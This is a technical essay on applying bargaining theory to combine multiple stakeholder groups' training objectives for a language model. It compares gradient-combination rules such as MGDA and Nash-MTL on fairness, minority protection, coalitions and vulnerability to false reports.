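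If the two personas agreed, another language model scored the outcome on a single scale of "collective agency", which covers knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. Anantaprayoon and colleagues report that the trained model became much better at resolving conflicts. But the reward didn't measure how much either persona had gained, so a one-sided agreement could earn as much as a balanced one if it scored as high.

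### Use in production

None of these papers reports that a laboratory has used MGDA, CAGrad, Nash-MTL or a max-min objective to train a deployed model. Zheng and colleagues work at AMAP, Alibaba's mapping business, but their results come from a benchmark, not a product. Lu and Jiang describe combining objectives with fixed or changing weights as common practice, and cite the Kimi models as an example of fixed weights. Companies publish little about how they balance objectives, so one could be using a bargaining rule without outsiders knowing. That company would have had little published evidence to rely on, because none of the experiments above that combined gradients used separate losses for real groups of people.

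## Bargaining at every step and bargaining over the whole training run

MGDA and Nash-MTL each divide the gains from a single update fairly by their own standards. But the result of the whole run also depends on where training began, and a long series of fair steps can end in an outcome that is unfair by both standards.

### Stuck at the start

The losses x² and (x − 1)², an example from Gupta and colleagues, can stand for two stakeholders: L, who wants x = 0, and R, who wants x = 1. Every point between 0 and 1 is Pareto stationary, so MGDA, Nash-MTL and the sum of unit gradients leave x where it starts. If training starts at x = 0.2, L keeps a loss of 0.04 and R a loss of 0.64.

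The problem remains when training starts outside the interval. From x = −0.5, both stakeholders want a larger x, and small steps under any of these rules move it up to 0, L's ideal, where training stops. L's loss has fallen from 0.25 to 0, while R's has fallen from 2.25 to 1 and could still fall further. The outcome favors L because the model started nearer to L's ideal.

Averaging reaches x = 0.5 from any start, but its end point depends on the units of the losses. If the developer multiplies L's loss by 9, the summed gradient becomes 18x + 2(x − 1), which is zero at x = 0.1.

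Navon and colleagues illustrate Nash-MTL with runs from five different starts. The runs end at various points on the Pareto front, and they describe these points as well balanced. But it matters to a stakeholder which of those points the developer's starting model leads to.

### One bargain over final losses

A developer could instead bargain once, over the losses at the end of training. This requires a fixed disagreement loss d_i for each stakeholder. The Nash solution then maximizes the product of the improvements d_i − ℓ_i, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms. Following the slope of that sum gives the update that Gupta and colleagues state for the Nash solution:

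Δ = η·Σ g_i/(d_i − ℓ_i),

where η is the step size. Nash-MTL also divides each gradient by a gain, but it uses the stakeholder's gain from the current step. Here the divisor is the stakeholder's total improvement over the disagreement loss, so the weights take account of how training has gone so far. They are also cheap to compute, since the developer needs only the current losses and can take the gradient of one weighted sum.

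With d = 1 for both stakeholders, the weights at x = 0.2 are about 1.04 for L and 2.78 for R. The update increases x, and training ends at 0.5. With d set to the starting losses, 0.04 and 0.64, the stakeholders have nothing to bargain over, because any other x makes one of them worse off.

| Method, starting from x = 0.2 | Final x | L's loss | R's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGDA, Nash-MTL or the sum of unit gradients | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
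| Averaging | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Averaging, L's loss multiplied by 9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Nash bargain over the run, d = 1 for both | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Nash bargain over the run, d = starting losses | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 |

The losses are in their original units. Multiplying L's loss by 9 would not change the Nash bargain over the run if the developer also multiplied L's disagreement loss by 9. DiBS also reaches 0.5, without using disagreement losses.

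Unlike the interval example, the running example leaves some room for mutual improvement. As before, each stakeholder's loss is half the squared distance from its ideal, so A starts 4 units away and B starts 1 unit away.

| Method | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8.00 | 0.50 |
| MGDA at every step | 7.71 | 0.21 |
| Egalitarian bargain over the run, d = starting losses | 7.71 | 0.21 |
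| Nash-MTL at every step | 7.19 | 0.31 |
| Nash bargain over the run, d = starting losses | 7.15 | 0.32 |
| Nash bargain over the run, d = loss at the other's ideal | 2.63 | 2.63 |

Nash-MTL's update direction makes equal angles with the two gradients, so with small steps A's and B's distances from their ideals shrink at the same rate. A starts 3 units further from its ideal than B, so it also ends 3 units further away.

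The outcome here depends heavily on the disagreement point and barely on whether training uses thousands of small Nash bargains or a single one. If Nash-MTL's result seems unfair to A, that is mainly because the starting model is used as the disagreement point.

### What counts as disagreement

No group can walk away from a training run, so the developer has to decide what each group should be guaranteed if the groups reach no agreement.

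Nash-MTL uses the current parameters as the disagreement point. This requires no extra data and, to first order, ensures that no step harms any stakeholder. But the division of gains after each step becomes the baseline for the next, so early advantages are never renegotiated.

*The base model*, before training on the groups' preferences, gives a fixed baseline. A group may then become worse off for part of the run, provided it ends up better off than it began. This baseline suits a developer who has promised that an update will leave nobody worse off. It is harder to defend if the base model already favours one group, because that group keeps its advantage, as L does at x = 0.2.

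*A model trained for each group alone* would show what the group gives up by sharing. With ample data, L and R would each reach zero loss with their own models. No shared model could match that for both, so a Nash bargain would have no solution. Real tasks may have the same problem, since Nash-MTL did worse than separate models on all eleven properties in QM9.

If data are scarce, separate models may be poor enough that both groups can gain from a bargain, but the group with more data then has the stronger position. Suppose L has more data, so its own model would have a loss of 0.5 and R's a loss of 1. The Nash solution moves from x = 0.5 to about 0.37, with losses of 0.14 for L and 0.39 for R. Having less training data seems a poor reason for R to do worse.

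*The other group's ideal* is the baseline in the interval example, where d = 1 because each stakeholder has a loss of 1 when the other gets its way entirely. This baseline does not depend on the starting model and treats L and R alike. In the running example, however, it raises B's loss from 0.50 to 2.63. And with many groups, if each group's baseline is its loss under the least favourable of the others' ideals, one new group with extreme demands can change everyone's baseline.

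### Kalai's step-by-step negotiation

When does dividing a problem into stages leave the final division unchanged? Kalai made this a condition on bargaining rules in 1977. Let S be a set of attainable outcomes inside a larger set T, and let F(T, d) be the outcome that a rule selects from T with disagreement point d. Step-by-step negotiation requires

F(T, d) = F(T, F(S, d)).

The parties may settle the smaller problem first and treat that settlement as the disagreement point for the rest. For example, a developer might train only the last layer and then unfreeze the others.

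Suppose two parties, A and B, can divide 10 units of gain however they like. The Nash solution gives them 5 each. Now suppose they first settle a smaller problem, in which A can get at most 8, B can get at most 2, and the possible agreements lie on or below the straight line between these extremes. The Nash solution gives A 4 and B 1. The parties then split the remaining 5 units equally, so A ends with 6.5 and B with 3.5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the same figures. The egalitarian solution gives each party 1.6 in the smaller problem and another 3.4 afterwards, so both end with 5, as they would have without the first stage.

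All proportional solutions have this property, and Kalai used it to characterize them, as O'Neill, Samet and colleagues (2004) point out in *Bargaining with an agenda*. The property is closely related to strong monotonicity.

MGDA behaves in much the same way. With small steps, the losses of all stakeholders with positive weight fall at the same rate. If every weight stays positive throughout the run, every loss will have fallen by the same amount when training stops. If the losses are also convex and the end point is Pareto optimal, that end point is the egalitarian bargain measured from the start of training. This is why the two egalitarian rows in the table agree.

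The match fails when a weight reaches zero, because that stakeholder then gains more than the others and MGDA never evens this out. Rachmilevitch shows that the extension of the egalitarian solution that distributes leftover gains violates step-by-step negotiation. Suppose the smaller problem allows A at most 3 and B at most 1, and both can get their maximum at once. The extended rule gives them those amounts, then splits the remaining 6 units of the larger problem equally, so A ends with 6 and B with 4. Bargaining once over all 10 units would give each of them 5.

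Rachmilevitch also studies parties who don't yet know how large the set of possible agreements will be. Under proportional solutions, they can always commit to some interim improvement for everyone without affecting the final division, whichever set they face. The interim deal protects them if talks collapse. A training run can also end early if money or computing time runs out, and a developer who uses MGDA can then release a checkpoint at which everyone has gained.

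### Gradual bargaining and Raiffa's solution

Kalai's condition must hold for every possible first stage, whereas O'Neill and colleagues take the agenda as given and require only that restarting from any agreement already reached continues along the same path. In their model, the set of possible agreements grows over time, and each agreement becomes the disagreement point for the next moment.

Over a short enough interval, the edge of the newly attainable set is almost a straight line or flat plane. On such a set, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both give each of n parties 1/n of the most it could gain, so in the limit they produce the same path. Any smooth, increasing transformation of a party's utility also leaves the path unchanged, because it is almost linear over a short interval.

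Only part of this carries over to gradient updates. Squaring a positive loss doesn't change exact Nash-MTL steps, for the reason O'Neill and colleagues give. But the set of gains from an update is an ellipsoid centred on the disagreement point, and it stays curved however small the step. With three or more stakeholders, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions can therefore differ at every step, and the difference can accumulate.

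Some interim agreements leave the Nash solution unchanged. *Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa bargaining solutions by disagreement point axioms* (1991) builds on the fact that this happens when the disagreement point moves part of the way straight towards the Nash solution. To use this property, a developer would have to know where the final solution lies. In the running example, the Nash bargain over the whole run improves A's loss 4.7 times as much as B's, but Nash-MTL's first step divides the gains four to one, so it immediately leaves the straight line from the disagreement point to that bargain.

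In the 1950s, Howard Raiffa proposed a method of bargaining in rounds. Each round calculates the most that each party could gain without harming anyone, gives each of the n parties 1/n of its own maximum gain, and makes the result the new disagreement point. In the running example, A could lower its loss by 1.58 and B by 0.33. The first round gives each party half of its possible reduction, which leaves losses of 7.21 for A and 0.33 for B. Further rounds lead to 7.15 and 0.32, the same as the Nash bargain over the run to two decimal places.

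Each round of Raiffa's solution takes account of every outcome that is still attainable, while a training step relies on a gradient, which describes only the effects of small changes to the current parameters. In *Robustness of intermediate agreements and bargaining solutions*, Anbarci and Sun identify forms of robustness to interim agreements that the Nash, proportional and Raiffa solutions satisfy. In *Integrating Raiffa and Nash approaches to bargaining using interim agreements*, Chatterjee and Chaturvedi (2024) find that the path of interim agreements converges to the Nash solution as the frictions in bargaining disappear. Their result concerns an equilibrium between strategic players, so it does not guarantee that a rule based only on the next update would also converge to the Nash solution.

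### Myerson's timing result

Each training step uses a batch of examples, and what the stakeholders can gain varies from batch to batch. The developer must choose whether to strike a separate bargain for each batch or a single bargain for all of them together. In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, Myerson (1981) studied a similar choice between assessing social welfare before some uncertainty is resolved and assessing it afterward.

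Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the parties face the problem S or the problem T. They can wait for the toss and then apply their rule, or agree beforehand on what to do in each case. Myerson's linearity condition requires the two approaches to give the same expected result:

F(½S + ½T) = ½F(S) + ½F(T).

Here ½S + ½T contains the expected gains from every possible plan. Linearity and Pareto optimality together imply that the rule is utilitarian. Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, calls linearity "time independence".

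A weaker condition, concavity, requires only that each party get at least as much on the left-hand side as on the right. Rachmilevitch interprets this as requiring that early agreement hurt no one. Myerson proved that a rule that satisfies concavity, Pareto optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives must be either utilitarian or egalitarian.

The Nash solution satisfies the other two conditions, so it must violate concavity. Suppose A and B have 2 units of gain to divide, and a separate deal with fixed terms gives A 4 units and B 1. If they handle the two deals separately, the Nash solution splits the 2 units equally, and A ends with 5 and B with 2. If they bargain over both together, it gives B both units, because the product of their total gains is larger at 4 × 3 than at 5 × 2. A therefore prefers to keep the deals separate.

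Separate bargains can also hurt everyone. Suppose farmers and nurses share a model with one parameter that controls how technical its farming answers are and another that controls how technical its medical answers are. Each group wants technical answers about its own subject and plain answers about the other. Raising the farming parameter by one unit increases the farmers' utility by 4 and lowers the nurses' by 1, while raising the medical parameter by one unit increases the nurses' utility by 4 and lowers the farmers' by 1.

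If every batch covers only one subject, the groups' gradients in each batch are exactly opposed, so MGDA, Nash-MTL and the sum of unit gradients never change the parameters. Yet raising both parameters would give each group a gain of 3. All three rules do raise both if every batch covers both subjects. Averaging the gradients raises both with either kind of batch. A developer who uses one of the first three rules has good reason to use large, mixed batches, which let the groups trade concessions on one subject for gains on another.

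Myerson's result supports averaging only if the developer can compare the groups' losses. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency of the relative utilitarian solution* (Baris, 2018) gives a version for rules that don't depend on the units used to measure each group's losses. Replacing Nash's independence axiom with a weaker form of linearity leads to relative utilitarianism, which adds up the parties' gains after measuring each as a share of the most that party could get. *Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2023) explains this weaker linearity as a form of consistency for an arbitrator who plans before knowing which problem will arise.

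Summing unit gradients applies the relative utilitarian rule to a single update, but it recalculates the best attainable gains at every step, so it stalls on the single-subject batches. To follow relative utilitarianism over the whole run, the developer would estimate once how far training could lower each group's loss, divide that group's loss by the estimate, and average the results as usual.

Pivato also argues that self-interested people would choose the utilitarian rule if they faced a random series of bargaining problems and had an equal chance of occupying each position. If the rule can't depend on the units used to measure utility, they would choose the relative utilitarian rule instead. A training run is also a long series of bargains, but its groups don't swap positions, so a group that loses at one step may well lose at the next thousand.

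### Measuring the length of an update

Every rule that limits the length of an update relies on some measure of distance between parameters. Navon and colleagues use ordinary Euclidean distance, which treats a change of 0.01 as equally large in every parameter. More generally, a developer could permit all updates with ΔᵀMΔ ≤ ε², where the matrix M determines how much a change in each direction counts. The attainable gains then form the ellipsoid

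U = {u : uᵀ(GᵀM⁻¹G)⁻¹u ≤ ε²}.

The matrix M⁻¹ changes all the dot products between gradients, and therefore the lengths and angles that the bargain depends on. It doesn't change which updates harm nobody or which parameters are Pareto stationary.

Nash-MTL's result depends on the units of the parameters, though not on those of the losses. Suppose changes along A's gradient count double in the running example. A's gradient then has an effective length of 2, B's has 0.90, and the angle between them is 106 degrees. Nash-MTL's first step divides the gains 2.2 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. Over the whole run, A's loss falls to 7.36 instead of 7.19, and B's falls to 0.28 instead of 0.31. MGDA still ends at 7.71 and 0.21, because both losses still fall at the same rate until no further joint improvement is possible.

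Optimizers use their own distance measures. Adam, for example, takes smaller steps, relative to the gradient, in parameters whose recent gradients have been large. Navon and colleagues compute the bargain in the Euclidean ball, then pass the combined gradient to an ordinary optimizer, which may rescale it. In the running example, Nash-MTL's update is about (0.5, 0.87). If the optimizer enlarges the first entry more than three times as much as the second, B loses from the step. The developer could avoid this mismatch by using the optimizer's scaling in the bargain's dot products, although Adam's averaging of past gradients would still alter the update.

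In *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) applied Nash-MTL to merging the specialized sub-networks, or experts, of a language model. The method they built on used matrices that adjust for curvature in parameter space. They removed these matrices from the bargaining step for consistency with the earlier algorithm of Navon and colleagues, which uses a Euclidean ball. They did not argue that Euclidean distance was fairer to the experts.

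A developer could also measure an update by how much it changes the probabilities of the model's answers. The bargain would then depend on which prompts are used for the measurement and, for small steps, would not depend on how the developer parameterizes the model. If the prompts reflect ordinary traffic, a change that affects only rare prompts counts as a short step, so a group that asks unusual questions can gain more within the same limit on step size. The same update would count as a long step if the developer measured it only on that group's prompts.

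## How each rule treats minority stakeholders

A group can be a minority because it has few members, because the developer has little data from it, or because it wants the opposite of what most other groups want. These don't always go together. A language with fifty million speakers may have very little training data, while a small religious community may want the same answers as everybody else to nearly every question. If the developer treats half the population as one stakeholder and divides the other half into five, the first half can be a minority among the stakeholders.

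The gradient of a group's average loss does not depend on the group's size, so ten people and ten million people who want the same thing produce the same gradient. When two groups have opposed preferences, their gradients have a negative dot product. A group's gradient is noisy if there is little data about the group.

### Little data

When a developer pools the data, each group's weight is its share of the examples. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes every such training objective as an implicit voting rule. Each label counts as one vote, so a person who labels a thousand answers has a thousand times the influence of a person who labels one.

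The mix of comparisons matters even when people agree. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives an example with one voter and three answers, in which the size of the reward model's parameters is fixed. Two of the three comparisons point in almost the same direction, while the third, between two very similar answers, points elsewhere. Training separates the first two pairs as widely as it can and ranks the third pair backwards, although the only voter stated a clear preference. Disagreements among several voters restrict the reward model in a similar way, and an answer that everybody prefers can receive the lower score. A group whose concerns appear in few comparisons can therefore lose on them even when nobody opposes it. Hollender and Kraiczy show that linear reward models respect unanimous preferences in an idealized setting where the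 comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal length.

Computing a separate gradient for each group removes the weighting by amount of data but not the noise from small samples. Suppose A and B have gradients of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other, so averaging, Nash-MTL and MGDA would all give each group 0.50. The batch has many examples from A but few from B, and the estimate of B's gradient is the true gradient plus a random error of the same length. We assume the error is at right angles to both true gradients, which is nearly always approximately true with billions of parameters.

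| Rule | A's true gain | B's true gain |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| MGDA | 0.66 | 0.09 |

Nash-MTL rescales B's gradient estimate to length 1, which shrinks the useful part along with the error. MGDA counts movement along the error as a gain for B, so it gives B less weight. Averaging wastes part of the step but doesn't bias it against B. The rules that usually protect a weak stakeholder are the worst for B here, unless the developer uses more of B's examples in each batch or averages B's gradient over several steps.

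### Two allies and an opponent

To isolate the effect of opposed preferences, suppose three stakeholders have exact gradients of length 1. Two are allies whose gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.8. The third's gradient has a cosine similarity of −0.5 with each ally's.

| Rule | Each ally's gain | Third stakeholder's gain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging and DualProj | 0.81 | 0.00 | 1.61 |
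| UPGrad | 0.60 | 0.33 | 1.52 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.58 | 0.36 | 1.51 |
| FairGrad, α = 2 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 1.47 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.44 |
| MGDA and equal shares | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1.42 |

Under averaging, the third stakeholder's own gradient contributes 1 to its gain before rescaling, and the gradients of the two allied stakeholders contribute −0.5 each, so its gain is zero. If another stakeholder joined the allies, the third stakeholder would lose. Nash-MTL gives the third stakeholder's gradient 1.6 times the weight of each ally's, and MGDA gives it almost as much weight as both allies' gradients combined.

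As protection for the third stakeholder increases, the allies lose more for each unit that stakeholder gains. They lose a total of 1.3 units per unit gained when the rule changes from averaging to Nash-MTL, and 1.7 when it changes from Nash-MTL to MGDA.

These figures don't show which rule is fair, because the third stakeholder may be a minority only in the number of stakeholders. If it represents half the population and each ally represents a quarter, averaging gives half the people nothing.

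### Counting a stakeholder twice

The table shows what happens when the developer lists the same stakeholder more than once. A and B again have exact gradients of length 1, 120 degrees apart, but the developer enters A's loss several times. Each cell gives A's gain, then B's.

| Rule | A once | A twice | A ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.87, 0.00 | 1.00, −0.42 |
| UPGrad | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.65, 0.33 | 0.82, 0.08 |
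| Nash-MTL | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.62, 0.37 | 0.79, 0.13 |
| MGDA | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |

Averaging adds A's gradient once for every copy of A. In Nash-MTL, a second copy of A changes the product of the gains to u_A²·u_B. This gives A's gain more weight, but B's gain can never fall below zero.

A second copy of A's gradient adds no new point to the convex hull, so duplicates don't affect MGDA, whether they come from a careless list of groups or from fake accounts. For the same reason, the number of people behind a gradient has no effect. If A stands for ten million people and B for ten, the ten million gain 0.50 on each update, although they could gain 0.87 without harming the ten. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives exactly equal shares, produces the same result.

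### The joint-bargaining paradox

If copies matter, so does how the developer divides stakeholders into groups. Suppose three people divide $30 and get nothing if they disagree. The Nash solution gives them $10 each. If two of them bargain as a unit, the unit and the third person get $15 each, which leaves the two partners with $7.50 each. John Harsanyi pointed out in 1977 that people can lose by bargaining together, and economists call this the Harsanyi paradox or joint-bargaining paradox.

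Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, extend the Nash solution to bargaining between groups and find that forming a coalition is unprofitable in pure bargaining, where nothing happens without everyone's consent. Their solution maximizes the product of everyone's gains, with each person's gain raised to the power 1/n, where n is the size of that person's group. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, in *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure*, show that five other ways of dividing gains between coalitions lead to the same solution in bargaining problems.

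The same thing happens in training if the developer merges the two allies from the earlier example into one stakeholder whose loss is the average of theirs.

| Rule | Allies separate: each ally, third | Allies merged: each ally, third |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.81, 0.00 | 0.42, 0.53 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.58, 0.36 | 0.46, 0.49 |
| MGDA | 0.47, 0.47 | 0.47, 0.47 |

Merging the two allies' losses changes nobody's preferences, but under averaging the third stakeholder goes from gaining nothing to gaining more than either ally. MGDA's result stays the same here because the allies' positions are symmetric. In general, merging can change MGDA's result too, because a merged loss hides any member who gains less than the group's average.

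Bergantiños and colleagues consider the paradox less serious when coalitions are fixed and nobody can leave, as when countries negotiate about emissions. Training groups are also fixed, because the developer defines them. This removes the members' incentive to leave, but farmers who get half the weight because somebody grouped them with fishers under "rural users" still have a reason to complain.

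Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, traces the paradox to how often each side gets to make proposals. When two of three bargainers merge, they share a single turn, so the outsider proposes half the time instead of a third. Vidal-Puga proposes giving each coalition turns in proportion to its size. In an example with three traders, two of them each expect 1.135 when bargaining alone and 1.125 when bargaining as a unit. With turns in proportion to size, each of the two expects 1.167 when they bargain as a unit.

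The remedy can be partial. *Bargaining among groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2010) derives a family of solutions from a consistency axiom and a few others. In each solution, a group's bargaining power is proportional to its size raised to a fixed exponent of zero or more, but the axioms don't determine which exponent to use. In the $30 example, an exponent of 0 gives each member of the pair $7.50, 0.5 gives $8.79, 1 gives $10 and 2 gives $12. The paradox disappears at 1, and above 1 the pair gains by merging.

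### Weighted Nash solutions

The exponents on the gains make these weighted Nash solutions. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, characterized the rules for two players that satisfy all of Nash's axioms except symmetry. Apart from extreme cases in which one player has all the power, they maximize

u_A^p · u_B^(1−p)

for some p between 0 and 1. Kalai also proved that these are the solutions that result from replicating the players in a symmetric problem. A weight of two thirds on A thus has the same effect as listing A twice and B once, and the columns of the table of copies also show the results for weights of 1/2, 2/3 and 10/11.

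Shamsian, Navon and colleagues (2023), in *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game*, brought this to training with a method called AuxiNash. It maximizes Σp_i·log(g_i·Δ), and the same steps as for Nash-MTL lead to

GᵀGα = p/α,

where p/α is the list of each p_i divided by α_i. A stakeholder's gradient now gets a weight proportional to p_i divided by its gain. Training still converges to a Pareto stationary point, even if p changes along the way.

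AuxiNash has one main task, and the other tasks matter only because they may help with it. It therefore learns the weights p during training by checking how they affect the main task's loss on held-out data. In a small demonstration with one helpful and one harmful auxiliary task, it learned to ignore the harmful one. Groups of people have no main task among them, so a developer who learned the weights this way would have to choose one group and weight the others by how much they help it.

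Weights that follow population avoid this. They also prevent the paradox in the example with the two allies, because a merged stakeholder with two thirds of the weight produces the same gains as two separate ones with a third each. The weights don't depend on the units of anyone's loss, because the weighted Nash solution is scale invariant. Each weight can therefore represent just the number of people in a group, whereas a coefficient under averaging also has to reflect the value of a unit of their loss.

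Population weights offer very small groups little protection. If groups of ten million and ten people have gradients 120 degrees apart, the ten gain about 0.000002 from a full step. Weighting by the square root of population, an exponent of 0.5 in Chae and Moulin's family, raises this to about 0.002. Unlike averaging, both weightings avoid harming the ten to first order, but a developer who wants them to benefit noticeably must use weights that are far from proportional to population.

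### Proportional representation

Under one standard from voting theory, a tenth of the people should determine about a tenth of the outcome, which falls between majority rule and equal power for every group. The weighted Nash solution meets this standard exactly in one simple case. Suppose the model can vary its answer, and each group values only its own favourite, so its gain is the probability π_k of that answer. With population shares w_k, the solution maximizes Σw_k·log π_k, which gives π_k = w_k. Groups of 50, 30 and 20 percent therefore get their favourite answers 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time. Maximizing the population-weighted sum of gains would always give the first group's answer, and maximizing the smallest gain would give each answer a third of the time.

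*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns this standard into an axiom called population-proportional alignment. The probability of each group's favourite answer must be at least some fraction α of that group's population share, where α can depend on the population but must be above zero. Standard RLHF without regularization violates the axiom for every such α. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other, it always gives the first.

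The groups in this approach are people with the same favourite, so the developer needn't label anyone. Pairwise comparisons, however, don't reveal everyone's first choice. Kim and colleagues bound the size of each group by the share of people who prefer its favourite to that answer's strongest rival, then make the probabilities proportional to the bounds. Consider the question of car-free streets again, with these rankings:

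- 50% prefer broad expansion, then expansion with exemptions, then current access.
- 30% prefer exemptions, then current access, then broad expansion.
- 20% prefer current access, then exemptions, then broad expansion.

The model gives the three answers in proportion to their bounds of 50, 50 and 20 percent, so they appear about 42, 42 and 17 percent of the time. Exemptions are overrepresented because the data don't distinguish people who rank them first from people who only prefer them to broad expansion.

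Kim and colleagues prove that no method can satisfy their proportionality axiom and also always choose an answer that beats every other by a majority. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, RLHF's choice beat a random film 78% of the time but gave some groups no representation. The proportional method won 60% of the time, and every group got at least 49% of its share. With a three-billion-parameter language model, the benefit varied with how the prompts divided simulated users. The lowest share rose from 38% with DPO to 50% when prompts divided them by preferred style, but only from 13% to 14% when prompts divided them by expertise.

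A developer could also train several reward models and choose them so that together they represent the population. Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, ask when k rankings can stand in for n people's rankings. They define three axioms, given here for ten output rankings:

- *Positional proportionality*: if 30% of people put an answer among their top five, at least three of the ten rankings must do so.
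- *Pairwise proportionality*: if 30% prefer one answer to another, at least three rankings must agree.
- *Proportionality for solid coalitions*: if 30% have the same five answers at the top, in whatever order, at least three rankings must have those five at the top.

The first and third axioms can always be satisfied on their own, and fast algorithms find suitable rankings. The second can be impossible to satisfy whenever k is at least 2 and n is at least k + 2, although it can be satisfied if people's preferences follow a single left-to-right scale. With ten rankings, a group below 10% has no guarantee under any of the axioms. The theory also assumes complete rankings, but real annotators compare only a few answers.

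If the ten reward models then became the stakeholders in a Nash bargain, several models would represent each large group and perhaps one would represent each small group. A group's size would then affect the bargain through the number of models representing it instead of through a weight.

Another test of proportionality is whether any group could do better with its own share of the resources. In *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* (2025), an elected committee is core-stable if no coalition of voters could use its proportional share of the seats to choose another committee that all its members prefer. Researchers have applied core stability to training one model on many clients' data.

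For a gradient update, the resource being shared is the length of the step. A coalition of m of the K stakeholders may take m/K of a full step in any direction that harms nobody. In the example with two allies, the third stakeholder could gain 0.28 from its third of a step, but averaging gives it nothing. The allies could gain 0.54 each from their two thirds, but MGDA gives them 0.47 each. Both rules fail the test. Nash-MTL passes it, giving each ally 0.58 and the third stakeholder 0.36.

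Nash-MTL always passes this test. As the proof of proportional fairness showed, if we divide each stakeholder's gain under any other update by their gain under Nash-MTL, the ratios add up to at most K. If the other update harms nobody, the ratios for a coalition of m members also add up to at most K. The coalition gets only m/K of a step, which lowers that limit to m. The m ratios can't all be above 1, so at least one member gains nothing by leaving the bargain. This is a stronger argument for Nash-MTL in pluralistic alignment than its benchmark scores, as long as every stakeholder represents the same number of people or the weights reflect the difference.

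A developer could also make such guarantees explicit. *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) maximizes the product of individual gains subject to constraints that represent what each coalition could obtain by itself.

### Collective Constitutional AI

A mathematical product taken across groups of real people has already helped shape a language model. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 US adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* how they turned the votes into a constitution, a written list of principles for training. The participants contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation, and cast 38,252 votes. An algorithm sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns.

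The team ranked each statement s by its group-aware consensus score,

GAC(s) = Π_g P(agree | g, s),

which multiplies together the estimated probabilities that a random member of each group agrees with the statement. This has the form of a Nash product with a disagreement point of zero agreement, and each group counts once, whatever its size. Suppose one group has 90% of the participants. A statement that 90% of the large group and 30% of the small one support has 84% support overall but a score of only 0.27. A statement with 70% support in both groups scores 0.49 and ranks higher.

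The team took the highest-ranked statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. The cut-off score was therefore about 0.72, so a statement needed about 85% support in each group, or 72% in one if the other was unanimous. Anthropic's *CCAI public comparison 2023* (2023) reports that the resulting constitution had 75 principles. The model trained on it showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's constitution and did equally well in language and mathematics.

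The score protects a minority from principles it rejects but doesn't help it obtain principles that only it wants. Suppose 95% of one group and 30% of the other support a principle, and a second principle has the reverse pattern. Each scores 0.29, and the constitution includes neither. If each group cares far more about its own principle than about the other's, both groups would prefer a constitution containing both principles. A Nash bargain over the whole constitution could produce that trade, but scoring statements one at a time cannot, and agree/disagree votes don't measure how much people care.

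The result also depends on how many groups the algorithm finds. A statement with 80% support in one group and 95% in the other scores 0.76 and passes. If the algorithm splits the first group into two halves, each with 80% support, the score falls to 0.61 and the statement fails.

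## How each rule can be gamed by false reports

A rule is *strategyproof* if no stakeholder can gain by reporting false preferences. None of the gradient-combination rules described so far is strategyproof, but the lies that benefit a stakeholder differ between rules. The table shows each stakeholder's true gain in the running example when one lies and the other is honest. Each cell lists A's gain, then B's.

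| Report | Averaging | MGDA | Nash-MTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 3.88, −0.28 | 0.76, 0.76 | 2.00, 0.50 |
| B multiplies its gradient by 10 | −0.46, 0.92 | 2.77, 0.28 | 2.00, 0.50 |
| A shrinks its gradient to length 0.1 | −1.68, 1.00 | 3.29, 0.08 | 2.00, 0.50 |
| A turns its gradient 50 degrees further from B's | 2.74, −0.97 | 3.15, 0.14 | 3.28, 0.09 |
| A invents a third stakeholder | 4.00, −0.48 | 3.28, 0.09 | 3.28, 0.08 |

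### Lies about length

Under averaging, a stakeholder gains by overstating its gradient. When B multiplies its gradient by ten, the update almost entirely favours B. If there is no limit on length, a stakeholder can produce any update it likes by sending a long enough gradient.

Suppose the developer rejects gradients longer than 10, and the two stakeholders can lie about the length of their gradients but not the direction. Each stakeholder's best strategy is then to report a length of 10, whatever the other reports. Averaging therefore adds two gradients of equal length, so the gains are 2.00 and 0.50, the same as under Nash-MTL.

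Under MGDA, which favours short gradients, a stakeholder can benefit by understating the length of its gradient. If A reports a length of 0.1 instead of 4, its gain rises from 0.76 to 3.29. Under averaging, the same lie would turn A's gain of 3.88 into a loss of 1.68, so a stakeholder has to know which rule the developer uses to benefit from lying.

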